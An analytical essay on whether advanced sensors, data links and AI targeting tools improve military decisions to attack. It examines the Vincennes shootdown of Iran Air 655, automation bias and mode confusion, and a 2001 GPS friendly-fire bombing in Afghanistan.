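# When Better Sensors and More Automation Led to Worse Decisions to Kill

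## The assumption that more information and speed improve decisions to kill

Armed forces use radar, drones, data links and, increasingly, artificial intelligence to find targets and decide whether to attack them. One reason they give for buying this equipment is that people who know more, and know it sooner, will make better decisions about whom to kill. This belief is plausible, but some cases seem to contradict it. In 1988, a US cruiser with one of the most advanced air-defence systems of its day shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. It is hard to tell whether such cases count against the belief, because nobody can know what the same crew would have done that day without the equipment.

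### The case for networks

The best-known form of this belief appeared in the United States in the late 1990s and was called network-centric warfare. Cebrowski and Garstka presented it in *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Alberts, Garstka and Stein, in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), defined it as fighting that gains combat power "by networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters". The contrast was with "platform-centric" war, in which each ship, tank or aircraft relies mainly on what its own sensors detect and what others can tell it by radio.

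Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski went on to direct the Office of Force Transformation, a Pentagon office charged with putting the idea into practice. *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* (2005), published by the office, makes the argument in four steps. Linked forces share more information. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone the same picture of the situation. This lets units coordinate among themselves and commanders act sooner. As a result, missions succeed far more often. The office called these steps a "working hypothesis" but thought that exercises and the recent wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had strongly supported it.

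The argument for more information and speed does not depend on perfect information. Alberts and his co-authors accepted that a force's knowledge may be far from complete, but argued that units with a shared understanding of what they do and don't know are still better off than units in "isolated ignorance". Speed can also allow more care, because a crew that learns an aircraft's course in one second instead of ten has nine more seconds to work out what the aircraft is. And a display that shows where friendly troops are, at night and in bad weather, ought to stop people from shooting at them.

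Some of the best evidence comes from mock air combat. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 training sorties in which some F-15 fighters had only voice radio and others also had Link 16, a data link that shows each aircraft's detections on every pilot's screen. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). With voice alone, the F-15s "destroyed" 3.10 opponents for each F-15 lost by day and 3.62 by night. With Link 16, the figures were 8.11 and 9.40.

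RAND's explanation starts with the limits of voice channels, over which controllers and pilots could describe about three aircraft every ten seconds. Each pilot then had to turn the spoken reports into a moving picture in his head. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, and each can carry the details of one aircraft. Pilots no longer had to build the picture themselves, so they had time to choose a better line of attack. Wingmen could join in instead of hanging back to guard against threats they could not see.

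This is a strong result, because the Air Force varied the communications and kept the type of fighter and the opponents' capability the same. RAND had no measurements of how pilots formed a picture of the situation or made choices, so that part of the explanation rests on a model and on interviews with pilots. The larger limitation is that the ratio only compares enemies destroyed with friends lost. The engagement RAND modelled contained four enemy aircraft, five friendly ones and no airliner. Link 16 made pilots much better at beating an enemy, but the exercise did not show whether it would also have helped them recognise an aircraft that was not an enemy.

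People doubted the theory from the start. Colonel T. X. Hammes of the US Marine Corps replied to Cebrowski and Garstka in the same magazine. As the title of his reply, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, suggests, he objected to the commercial analogies they had used to predict how networks would change war. The Office of Force Transformation itself passed on a warning from the strategist Michael Handel that wars fought with near-perfect information were "a chimera". Alberts and his co-authors conceded that speed of command could be irrelevant or even harmful, but answered that a network lets commanders go faster when appropriate without forcing them to do so otherwise.

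That answer is weaker if superiors reward speed for its own sake. In a January memorandum from the US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly with military AI was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Much of the memorandum concerns how quickly the department adopts AI, but Hegseth also ordered monthly reporting on "operational cycle-time" for a set of priority projects. One of these covers AI agents for battle management, through to "kill chain execution". Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command restated the old assumption during the war with Iran, when he said that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (DefenseScoop, March 2026). He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

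### What counts as a better decision

The speed and the quality of targeting decisions need separate measures, and the published figures are mostly about speed. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and Cooper put the total at more than 5,500 by 11 March. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2026 that a 20-person team had done targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. The team used the Maven Smart System, the US military's data-fusion and targeting platform, built by Palantir. These figures measure speed and labour, but not how many of the targets were the right ones. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that observers worry such speed leaves too little room for human oversight.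 That worry is a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't show how many there were.

The law of war sets most of the standard for a good decision to kill. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), attackers may aim only at fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. The expected harm to other civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare those civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one.

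The United States has not ratified that protocol, but its Law of War Manual now contains a similar duty. In 2023, the Department of Defense updated the manual to tell personnel to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In the earlier text, which Lawfare quotes, the department denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status.

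Forces must also obey their rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) describes as official directives on when, where, how and against whom they may use force. They should avoid fratricide, an attack that kills or injures members of their own or allied forces. A better decision is therefore one more likely to meet these demands while serving the commander's aims, and very often it is a decision not to fire.

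A crew can obey every rule and still kill a busload of civilians, because the US manual judges a decision by whether people made it in good faith on the information they had at the time. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* points out that the meaning of "feasible" has changed as armies have found new ways to gather and combine information. A commander with a drone overhead may have to check things that a commander with binoculars could not. Better sensors can therefore raise the legal standard without ensuring that people meet it.

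Software can improve the average decision to attack and still cause more people to be killed by mistake if it also lets a force attack more often. If a force makes 1,000 attacks a month and picks the wrong target in 2% of them, it makes 20 mistakes. If new software halves the error rate and lets the force make 5,000 attacks a month, it makes 50. Quoting only the error rate or only the total number of mistakes is therefore misleading.

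### People working with machines

When a radar or other sensor detects something, the combat system opens a *track*, a record with a number, position, speed and assumed identity. A track can look orderly and still describe the wrong object. To help identify an aircraft, crews use *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio system that requests a code from the aircraft's transponder. A correct reply marks the aircraft as a friend, but one that doesn't reply isn't necessarily an enemy.

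Further along there may be a *decision-support system*, software that gathers data and recommends options for a person to accept or reject. A satnav recommends routes, for example, and Maven's recommendations include targets.

Equipment of this kind changes the operator's job to *supervisory control*, in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when necessary instead of doing the task by hand. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, gives car cruise control as a simple case of a machine taking over part of a task, with the driver watching the speed instead of working the pedal. It also reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the operator. Two levels in between matter a great deal for weapons: one where the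 computer fires only if the operator approves, and one where it fires unless the operator objects within a limited time.

People who monitor an automated system may rely on it more than its accuracy warrants, which is called *automation bias*. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide the resulting errors into two types. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a driver changes lanes without looking because the blind-spot light stayed off. An error of commission is following the machine's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over the word of its branch managers, 736 of whom were wrongly convicted or taken to court.

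The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, a driver might ignore the satnav's detour because it was wrong once last year, and end up in a traffic jam. *Calibrated reliance* lies between the two and means trusting a system as much as its accuracy in the given situation warrants. Most people treat weather forecasts this way, believing them for tomorrow and doubting them for next month.

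Some errors have little to do with trust. *Mode confusion* is acting on a false belief about what state or setting a device is in, as when a driver thinks the car is in reverse and hits the garage wall. *Information overload* occurs when more information makes a decision worse because people can't process it in the time they have. For example, a driver may miss the one relevant sign among a dozen at a junction.

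*Confirmation bias* is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Someone waiting for a friend at a station sees a stranger in a similar coat and takes a wave meant for somebody else as proof that the stranger is the friend. Information overload can make this bias worse. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, give the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where hundreds of alarms went off within a short time. The operators coped by settling on wrong explanations and ignoring some of the readings that didn't fit. The plant also had no instrument showing the level of coolant in the reactor core, which the operators needed to know.

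### Three claims about a mistaken attack

People who blame technology for a mistaken attack may mean that the technology was present, that it contributed to the mistake, or that the decision was worse than it would have been without it. These three claims need different evidence and are easy to confuse.

It is usually easy to show that the technology was present, but this proves very little because modern forces take their sensors and computers everywhere. Showing that it contributed is harder, because an investigator has to trace a path from the equipment to the decision, for instance from a confusing display to a misread altitude to an order to fire. Technology that contributed to a bad decision may still improve decisions overall, just as a seat belt can break a driver's collarbone in a crash that might have killed the driver without it. Only the claim that the technology made the outcome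 worse contradicts the belief that it improves decisions, and one such outcome refutes only the belief that it improves every decision. To refute the belief that it helps on average, one needs error rates with and without it.

Whether a crew would have decided better without a system also depends on what "without it" means. Without its radar, a warship's crew might never have noticed the airliner, or might have seen it late and fired in panic. Without the data link, they would have used the radio. Critics and defenders of a system tend to have different alternatives in mind.

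Accident investigations seldom provide the missing comparison between old and new equipment, because investigators arrive after something has gone wrong. Suppose that two fleets each meet 10,000 unidentified aircraft, and that the fleet with old equipment wrongly fires on ten of them and the fleet with new equipment on four. Investigators of those four mistakes will find the new equipment in every case, and quite possibly a misread screen, even though the new fleet made fewer mistakes. They would find the same things if the old fleet had made only two mistakes. To tell the two situations apart, they would need to know how many aircraft the old fleet met and how many it wrongly fired on, but they have no reason to collect those figures when investigating the new fleet's mistakes. Successes don't provide the comparison either, because a correct shot with the new equipment doesn't prove that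 the crew would have missed, or misjudged, with the old.

Experiments such as the Link 16 trials can compare decisions made with and without a new system, and in some of them extra information or automated advice has made people's decisions worse. But experiments are less realistic than combat. Civilian-harm figures for a whole campaign cover more than a single accident, but other things change while a force is buying software. According to Human Rights Watch, Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams meant to limit harm to civilians during the same period in which he was pressing for faster AI. If civilian deaths rose afterwards, the software would be only one possible cause.

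A single investigation comes closest to testing this assumption when someone nearby, with simpler equipment or none, saw the same aircraft or vehicle and judged it correctly. Even then, that person may have judged better because they were under less threat or had more time.

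## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles, had tracked the airliner from take-off and measured a steady climb. The captain fired after his crew told him that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

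Investigators could compare these two versions because Aegis recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his report and reviews of it by General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

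### The seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, both were attacking merchant ships, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. US commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

In late June 1988, Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. US intelligence warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Over the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. The crew of the Vincennes therefore had some reason to expect an aircraft they challenged to be military.

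At 06:43 GMT on 3 July, the cruiser Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at the Vincennes's helicopter. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, on a course towards the two ships. Its transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. Only military aircraft use Mode II, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with the equipment for it.

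The table sets the Aegis data beside what the crew said at the time or remembered afterwards. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, Mode III code 6760 | An operator entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for anything coming from Iran. Some of the crew later remembered hearing that an F-14 had taken off. |
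| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, Mode III only | The identification supervisor announced a Mode II code, 1100, and a possible F-14. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its headquarters that an F-14 was approaching. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, still climbing | One operator later remembered that the aircraft had started to descend by now. |
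| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Towards the end of this minute, the captain began to hear that the aircraft was descending. |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, more than 12,000 feet, 380 knots | The captain turned the firing key. The identification supervisor later remembered 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hit. The ship later reported that it had shot down an F-14. |

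The recorded radio warnings show that some of the crew were reading the altitude correctly as the aircraft climbed steadily. Operators gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 feet at 06:52. In two of these warnings, they addressed it as a fighter. Others in the crew had already decided it was an F-14.

Fogarty concluded that Captain Will Rogers also received correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports about aircraft to the ship's leaders, then began calling out a falling altitude. Three other people supported him, although Crowe doubted that they had all reached this conclusion independently. Rogers turned the firing key about 20 seconds later.

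Some crew members' memories of a descent probably came from after the missiles hit. Several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and a message from the ship that evening gave the same figure. Fogarty matched one crew member's figure to the altitude of the falling wreck 33 seconds after impact. The testimony is therefore a poor guide to what people saw on their screens before the launch.

### The IFF query left at the airport

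The F-14 label came mainly from one reading on IFF equipment. To question an aircraft, the identification supervisor selected, or "hooked", its symbol on his screen. A separate unit then sent the query and showed replies from a chosen area, called the range gate. The gate did not follow the aircraft, so the supervisor had to move it by hand as the symbol moved away from the airport.

According to Fogarty's analysis, the supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds without moving the gate. In a case of mode confusion, he believed the unit was interrogating the approaching aircraft while it was still receiving signals from the airport. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the runway could have answered. The reply was Mode II code 1100, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

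Nobody identified the aircraft that sent this reply. Fogarty thought that an F-14, an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport could have sent it, and Crist called this explanation plausible but impossible to verify. The explanation does fit the records well. The supervisor's unit showed the military code only briefly, and the main Aegis computer never attached the code to the airliner. When the tactical information coordinator queried the airliner again, he got only a Mode III reply. He still reported the airliner as an F-14, which looks like confirmation bias.

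Crowe argued that the false code made little difference because without it the aircraft would have remained an unidentified track that the crew assumed to be hostile, and a real attacker could have sent a civilian code or none. But the F-14 label also influenced the regional task force commander. At 06:51, the Vincennes told him that an F-14 was approaching and asked whether he agreed with shooting at it. He agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no usable data link to check the report, and Fogarty attributed his agreement partly to his confidence in Aegis, although people had entered the label.

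### One aircraft and two track numbers

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. One theory concerns the track numbers that ships assign to aircraft. Two ships sharing data may assign the same aircraft different numbers until their computers match the tracks. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, numbered it 4131. At 06:48, the Vincennes's system matched the two tracks and kept 4131.

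This left the old number free. At 06:51, the British warship HMS Manchester joined the data link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered 4474 after that would have seen the speed and altitude of the wrong aircraft.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents this mistake as fact. In its account, Rogers asked about track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. Fogarty's timeline does not include this exchange. He concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred, because the number 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. That finding rules out one kind of computer error, but a person could still have entered the old number by mistake.

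There is some evidence that someone on the crew mistook another aircraft's speed for the airliner's. Fogarty's timeline shows that at 06:52 an operator spent five seconds viewing track 4474, the number under which he had followed the airliner a few minutes earlier. He now saw a different aircraft, flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the supposed F-14. The airliner never flew faster than about 385 knots in the data Fogarty reported.

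Other details fit less well. Track 4474 was above 11,000 feet when the operator looked at it, not at 7,800, and it disappeared from the ship's system about 40 seconds later. It had probably gone by the time the false reports reached the captain. The internal voice circuit that carried those reports was not on the list of channels the ship recorded. Analysts also could not recover what Rogers and his two main assistants had called up on their own consoles.

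In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) tested the theory with the unclassified evidence. She plotted the altitudes, ranges, speeds and times that witnesses remembered against the Aegis data, used correlation and regression to measure how closely sets of figures moved together, and interviewed Rogers. One might expect the witnesses' errors to scatter if they had misremembered under stress, but the errors should resemble another aircraft's flight if they had looked at that aircraft.

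Dotterway concluded that the figures supported Rogers's explanation, which involved a second aircraft and a problem with track numbers. She thought the most important cause was the crew's failure to tell the two aircraft apart, and that stress mattered less than the inquiry had supposed. In her view, the ship's organisation lacked "negative feedback", meaning checks that would have caught and corrected the mistake.

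Her method can show that the crew's errors form a pattern, but not who entered which number or when. It also depends on memories that people reported after they knew what had happened, and some of these seem to mix up the moments before and after the impact. The abstract of *The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) calls the switch of track numbers only "one possible explanation", but the recorded look-up of 4474 makes it a serious one. Stress could also have contributed to the switch, since a person under pressure is more likely to enter an old number.

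### Altitude on the displays

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed ships and aircraft on a map. Operators could attach a label of up to 24 characters to any symbol, and one of them labelled the airliner as an F-14. Everyone could see this label, although it was the least reliable piece of information about the aircraft. Altitude was one of the most useful, but the large screens could not show it in real time.

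To find the altitude, an officer had to select the track and read a number on a small text display at his own console. The display also gave speed, course and distance, but Fogarty's description mentions no rate of climb. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the officer had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one.

Fogarty suggested that this display might explain the false reports even if there was no second aircraft. The tactical information coordinator was calling out updates as the airliner came closer. He may have read out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners mistook it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself.

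The weapons controls also took up attention in the last two minutes. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. Another operator asked more than 20 times for permission to assign a guidance radar before the officer completed the steps that allowed it. These problems occupied two people who might otherwise have checked the track, though they did not cause the airliner to be misidentified as an F-14 and may have delayed the launch slightly.

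### Stress and the reviewers' disagreement

At 06:50, one of the ship's two main guns jammed during the fight with the gunboats. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at them. The turn threw books and loose equipment from the desks and consoles. Rogers regarded the boats as the most immediate threat. He learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire.

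When Fogarty found that the tapes contradicted the witnesses, he asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had ended. Drawing on their analysis, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. The experts said the tactical information coordinator may have experienced "scenario fulfillment." Once convinced that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he may have unconsciously altered what he saw to fit that belief.

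This explanation is plausible, but it could apply to almost any false report made in a crisis. The evidence about how the crew was organised is more specific. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and given that officer's usual job to someone less experienced, who had not completed the formal qualification. The coordinator thought this replacement was weak and began to take the lead. Crist concluded that the change had removed a check on the reports reaching the captain.

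Crist also criticized the officer beside Rogers for passing on the report of a dive without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. The officer told investigators that he had worked with these people, thought them reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had determined the decision to fire, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Yet Fogarty described altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. Rogers had also held his fire at 20 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He was evidently still open to evidence that it was harmless, so a correct report of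 a climb might have changed his decision.

None of the three officers blamed Rogers for the shootdown. Crowe wrote that Iran bore the principal responsibility because its boats had started the fight and its authorities had let an airliner fly into it. The U.S. Department of Defense withdrew an administrative censure that Crist had reported. The officers' views on blame call for caution because they were judging their own forces. The tape data are less open to that concern because they contradicted the crew's account, and witnesses on the Sides confirmed that the plane was climbing.

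Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF gate follow a hooked track. He also wanted crews to train among simulated airliners. Crowe suggested an indicator showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. After visiting a mock-up of the Aegis control room, he added that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest and should not have to look back and forth between displays.

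### What the crew of USS Sides saw

The crew of the Sides, a frigate without Aegis, tracked the same aircraft. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged that the plane was not a threat. According to Fogarty, he relied on the plane's path, its lack of radar signals, what he knew of the F-14's ability to attack ships, and previous experience. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft farther west.

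The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* reports that Carlson thought track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command goes further and writes that he judged it to be a civilian airliner. Two of his operators certainly reached that conclusion after reading the Mode III code and identifying a regular commercial flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it, so information was getting lost on the Sides too.

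This comparison shows that people could judge the aircraft correctly without Aegis, but not that the crew of the Vincennes would have done so with the Sides's equipment. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was heading for the Vincennes, so Carlson had more time than Rogers to correct a wrong judgment. His crew had also locked a fire-control radar on the airliner at 06:48, so they had not dismissed the danger from the start.

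Better equipment may have done harm in a less direct way. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Aegis was giving the Vincennes a better picture than his own. If so, he withheld a correct assessment because of the system's reputation. That would be an indirect form of automation bias, since he trusted what he supposed another ship's system was showing.

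The Montgomery, about five miles from the Vincennes, never detected the airliner on radar. Its crew therefore could not misidentify the plane on radar, but they also would have had no early warning of a real attack.

### Two opposed readings of the same data

Some writers blame the machine, and others blame the crew for failing to use it. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines software in four military accidents, argues that the way officials and contractors developed such systems "set end-users up to fail". Lawfare calls automation bias a primary cause of the shootdown. By contrast, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the shootdown as an example of how algorithm aversion can cause harm. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

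The inquiry does not support that last claim. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis had recorded a climb, a moderate speed and a Mode III code, which fitted an airliner but could also have come from a military aircraft. The track's identity label came from the crew, who had entered it first as an assumed enemy and then as an F-14, so an officer who trusted it would have been wrong.

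A narrower version of the claim is correct. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis command system had been his only source of tactical information. But algorithm aversion is the wrong name for what happened, because Kahn and colleagues describe people who received a correct answer and refused it. The officer beside Rogers failed to check his console because he trusted the men reporting to him, not because he distrusted the console. Those men seem to have believed that they were reading the machine correctly.

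Automation bias explains only part of the case. The identification supervisor accepted a machine's reading too readily, but the IFF unit was probably showing a real signal. He was mistaken about which area the unit was receiving signals from. Aegis also did not recommend an attack for the crew to approve. One of its automatic rules could mark a track as an assumed enemy, but only at speeds from 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and the airliner was flying at about a third of the minimum.

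The case that the design contributed is stronger. The fixed IFF gate could explain how the aircraft came to be labeled an F-14, and the later altitude mistake was harder to notice because the large screens didn't show altitude. Crowe and Fogarty both insisted that Aegis had worked as designed, but that doesn't show the design was good. The crew also contributed, because several people had access to the correct altitude and the captain still heard the wrong one.

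It is much less certain that the decision was worse than it would have been without Aegis. Crowe pointed out that the system's long-range radar normally gives a crew more time, but the Vincennes was only 47 miles from the airport. Fogarty observed that naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". A ship with shorter-range missiles might have had to wait until lookouts could see the aircraft, though its crew might equally have fired in panic.

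The crew most needed a way to learn who was flying the aircraft, and more radar data would not have provided it. US ships in the Gulf had a single VHF radio, tuned to the civilian distress frequency, so they could not monitor that frequency and talk to civilian air traffic controllers at the same time. Changing the radio's preset channels could take more than an hour. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy talking to those controllers to hear the warnings. Even if he heard them, their wording didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

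### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The shootdown helped to start Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace the programme to both the Vincennes and the Stark incidents. The Vincennes crew had fired at a harmless aircraft and the Stark crew had failed to stop a dangerous one, so teaching crews to hold their fire would have addressed only one of the two failures.

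The researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated the control room of an Aegis cruiser, where they tested Navy teams and recorded the kinds of errors the teams made. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that, at baseline, existing systems served even experienced officers poorly in crowded coastal peacekeeping scenarios. This supports Crowe's complaint about the displays with evidence from people other than the Vincennes crew.

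The team then designed a prototype with six modules. Older displays left officers to collect separate readings and combine them in their heads, whereas the prototype combined the information needed for a particular judgement. The designers based it on how experienced people decide. An officer often recognises a situation because it resembles one he has seen before. When it is unfamiliar, he builds an explanation and tests whether the evidence fits. On the Vincennes, the explanation was that an F-14 was attacking, and a useful display would have made the evidence against it hard to miss.

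The baseline result comes from the old displays, so it cannot show how many mistakes the new ones would prevent. Testing that would require comparing the old and new displays with teams that face both airliners and real attackers. If every aircraft were harmless, a display that merely made people slower to fire would look good. The 2024 incident in which another Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy jet does not settle the question either.

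The Navy researchers did not expect displays alone to solve the problem. McCarthy and colleagues describe a computer-based trainer that taught air-warfare skills at the student's own pace. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith), written after the programme's first seven years, sets out plans to study the new displays and the training together. Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress decision support system*, examined how easy the prototype was to use. Ease of use was worth checking because the Vincennes's crew had the correct altitude on their consoles and still misreported it to their captain.

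## Wrong and rejected coordinates: Shawali Kowt, 2001, and the Kunduz hospital, 2015

Two US air attacks in Afghanistan went wrong because of how people handled the coordinates of a place on the ground, which are simpler information than the identity of an aircraft. Near the village of Shawali Kowt in 2001, an American airman sent a bomber the wrong coordinates, apparently because he misunderstood his GPS receiver's display. In 2015, the crew of a gunship over the city of Kunduz received the right coordinates but rejected them and fired on a hospital.

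### The battery change at Shawali Kowt

On 5 December 2001, US Special Forces and Afghan fighters held a hilltop north of Kandahar, with Taliban troops across the river. They were escorting Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader that day. An Air Force controller in the group called for a strike on the Taliban, but a B-52 bombed the hilltop instead. It dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM, an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that steers it to a set of coordinates by GPS.

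Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, reported an unnamed senior defence official's explanation. The controller had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position for a Navy jet, in minutes and seconds. Minutes later he recalculated it in decimal degrees, which the B-52 crew needed, and the battery died just after he recorded the result. When he changed the battery, the receiver restarted showing its own coordinates. He did not know that it always did this, and he passed those coordinates to the bomber.

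The bomb's accuracy made the mistake deadlier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire*, a JDAM should land within 13 metres of its coordinates, and military officials wanted friendly troops at least a quarter of a mile from a bomb that size.

Three Americans died. *Defense Department Report, December 5* gave the first official count of Afghan dead, five. Loeb repeated that figure in March and reported that 20 Americans and 18 Afghans were injured. But the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* put the Afghan dead at about 25, based on interviews with local officials and survivors. A US Central Command spokesman said he had no reason to challenge the higher figure and admitted, "We do not have good numbers."

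The evidence for the battery explanation is weak. The Los Angeles Times printed the same explanation three days after Loeb, but its sources were also anonymous defence officials, possibly the same ones. Central Command would not comment while it reviewed its own investigation. A key list for the receiver, *Operator Controls and Indicators, Precision Lightweight (PLGR)*, shows one key for the position menu and another for waypoints (stored locations). This is consistent with the explanation but does not establish what the receiver displayed after a battery change.

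The Los Angeles Times found no record that the airman was wounded, although a bomb aimed at his receiver should have landed almost on top of him. He may have walked away from the spot after reading the coordinates. The explanation that the bomb was aimed at his receiver is plausible and specific, but it has not been established.

### How mode confusion happens

If the official was right, the receiver worked properly and gave accurate coordinates, but the controller was wrong about which location they marked. This would be mode confusion, as the misdirected IFF query on the Vincennes probably was. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes such errors as joint breakdowns of person and machine, because they require both a user who loses track of the device's state and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on that state.

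A device is more likely to cause this confusion if it can change state silently. Users don't look for a change they didn't ask for, so the device has to make it obvious. Someone under fire may not notice a small word in the corner of a screen.

The danger grows when one display field has two meanings. In one airliner cockpit, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight-path angle. Two very different instructions, to descend at 2,500 feet per minute or at 2.5 degrees, looked almost the same on it. A GPS receiver that shows its own position and a target's position in the same format has a similar problem, especially when the target is just across a river and most of the digits match.

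Restarts add another risk, because a device usually comes back on in a state its designers chose, not the one the user left it in. An oven clock that flashes 00:00 after a power cut does little harm because everyone can see that it is wrong, but the receiver reportedly came back with a believable position. The change of format may also have hidden the mistake. A position of 31 degrees 45 minutes becomes 31.75 in decimals, so the controller could not tell at a glance that the new figures gave a different position from the ones he had given the Navy jet.

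The best-known research on this problem is about airliners. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots used the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, which can steer the aircraft along a programmed route. They surveyed 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied with descriptions of times the system had surprised them. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the system had stopped holding the chosen rate of climb or descent because that rate was taking the airspeed out of range. The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft.

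They then built the problems they had found into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it, 14 of whom had experience with this kind of cockpit on airline routes. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but unusual situations were much harder.

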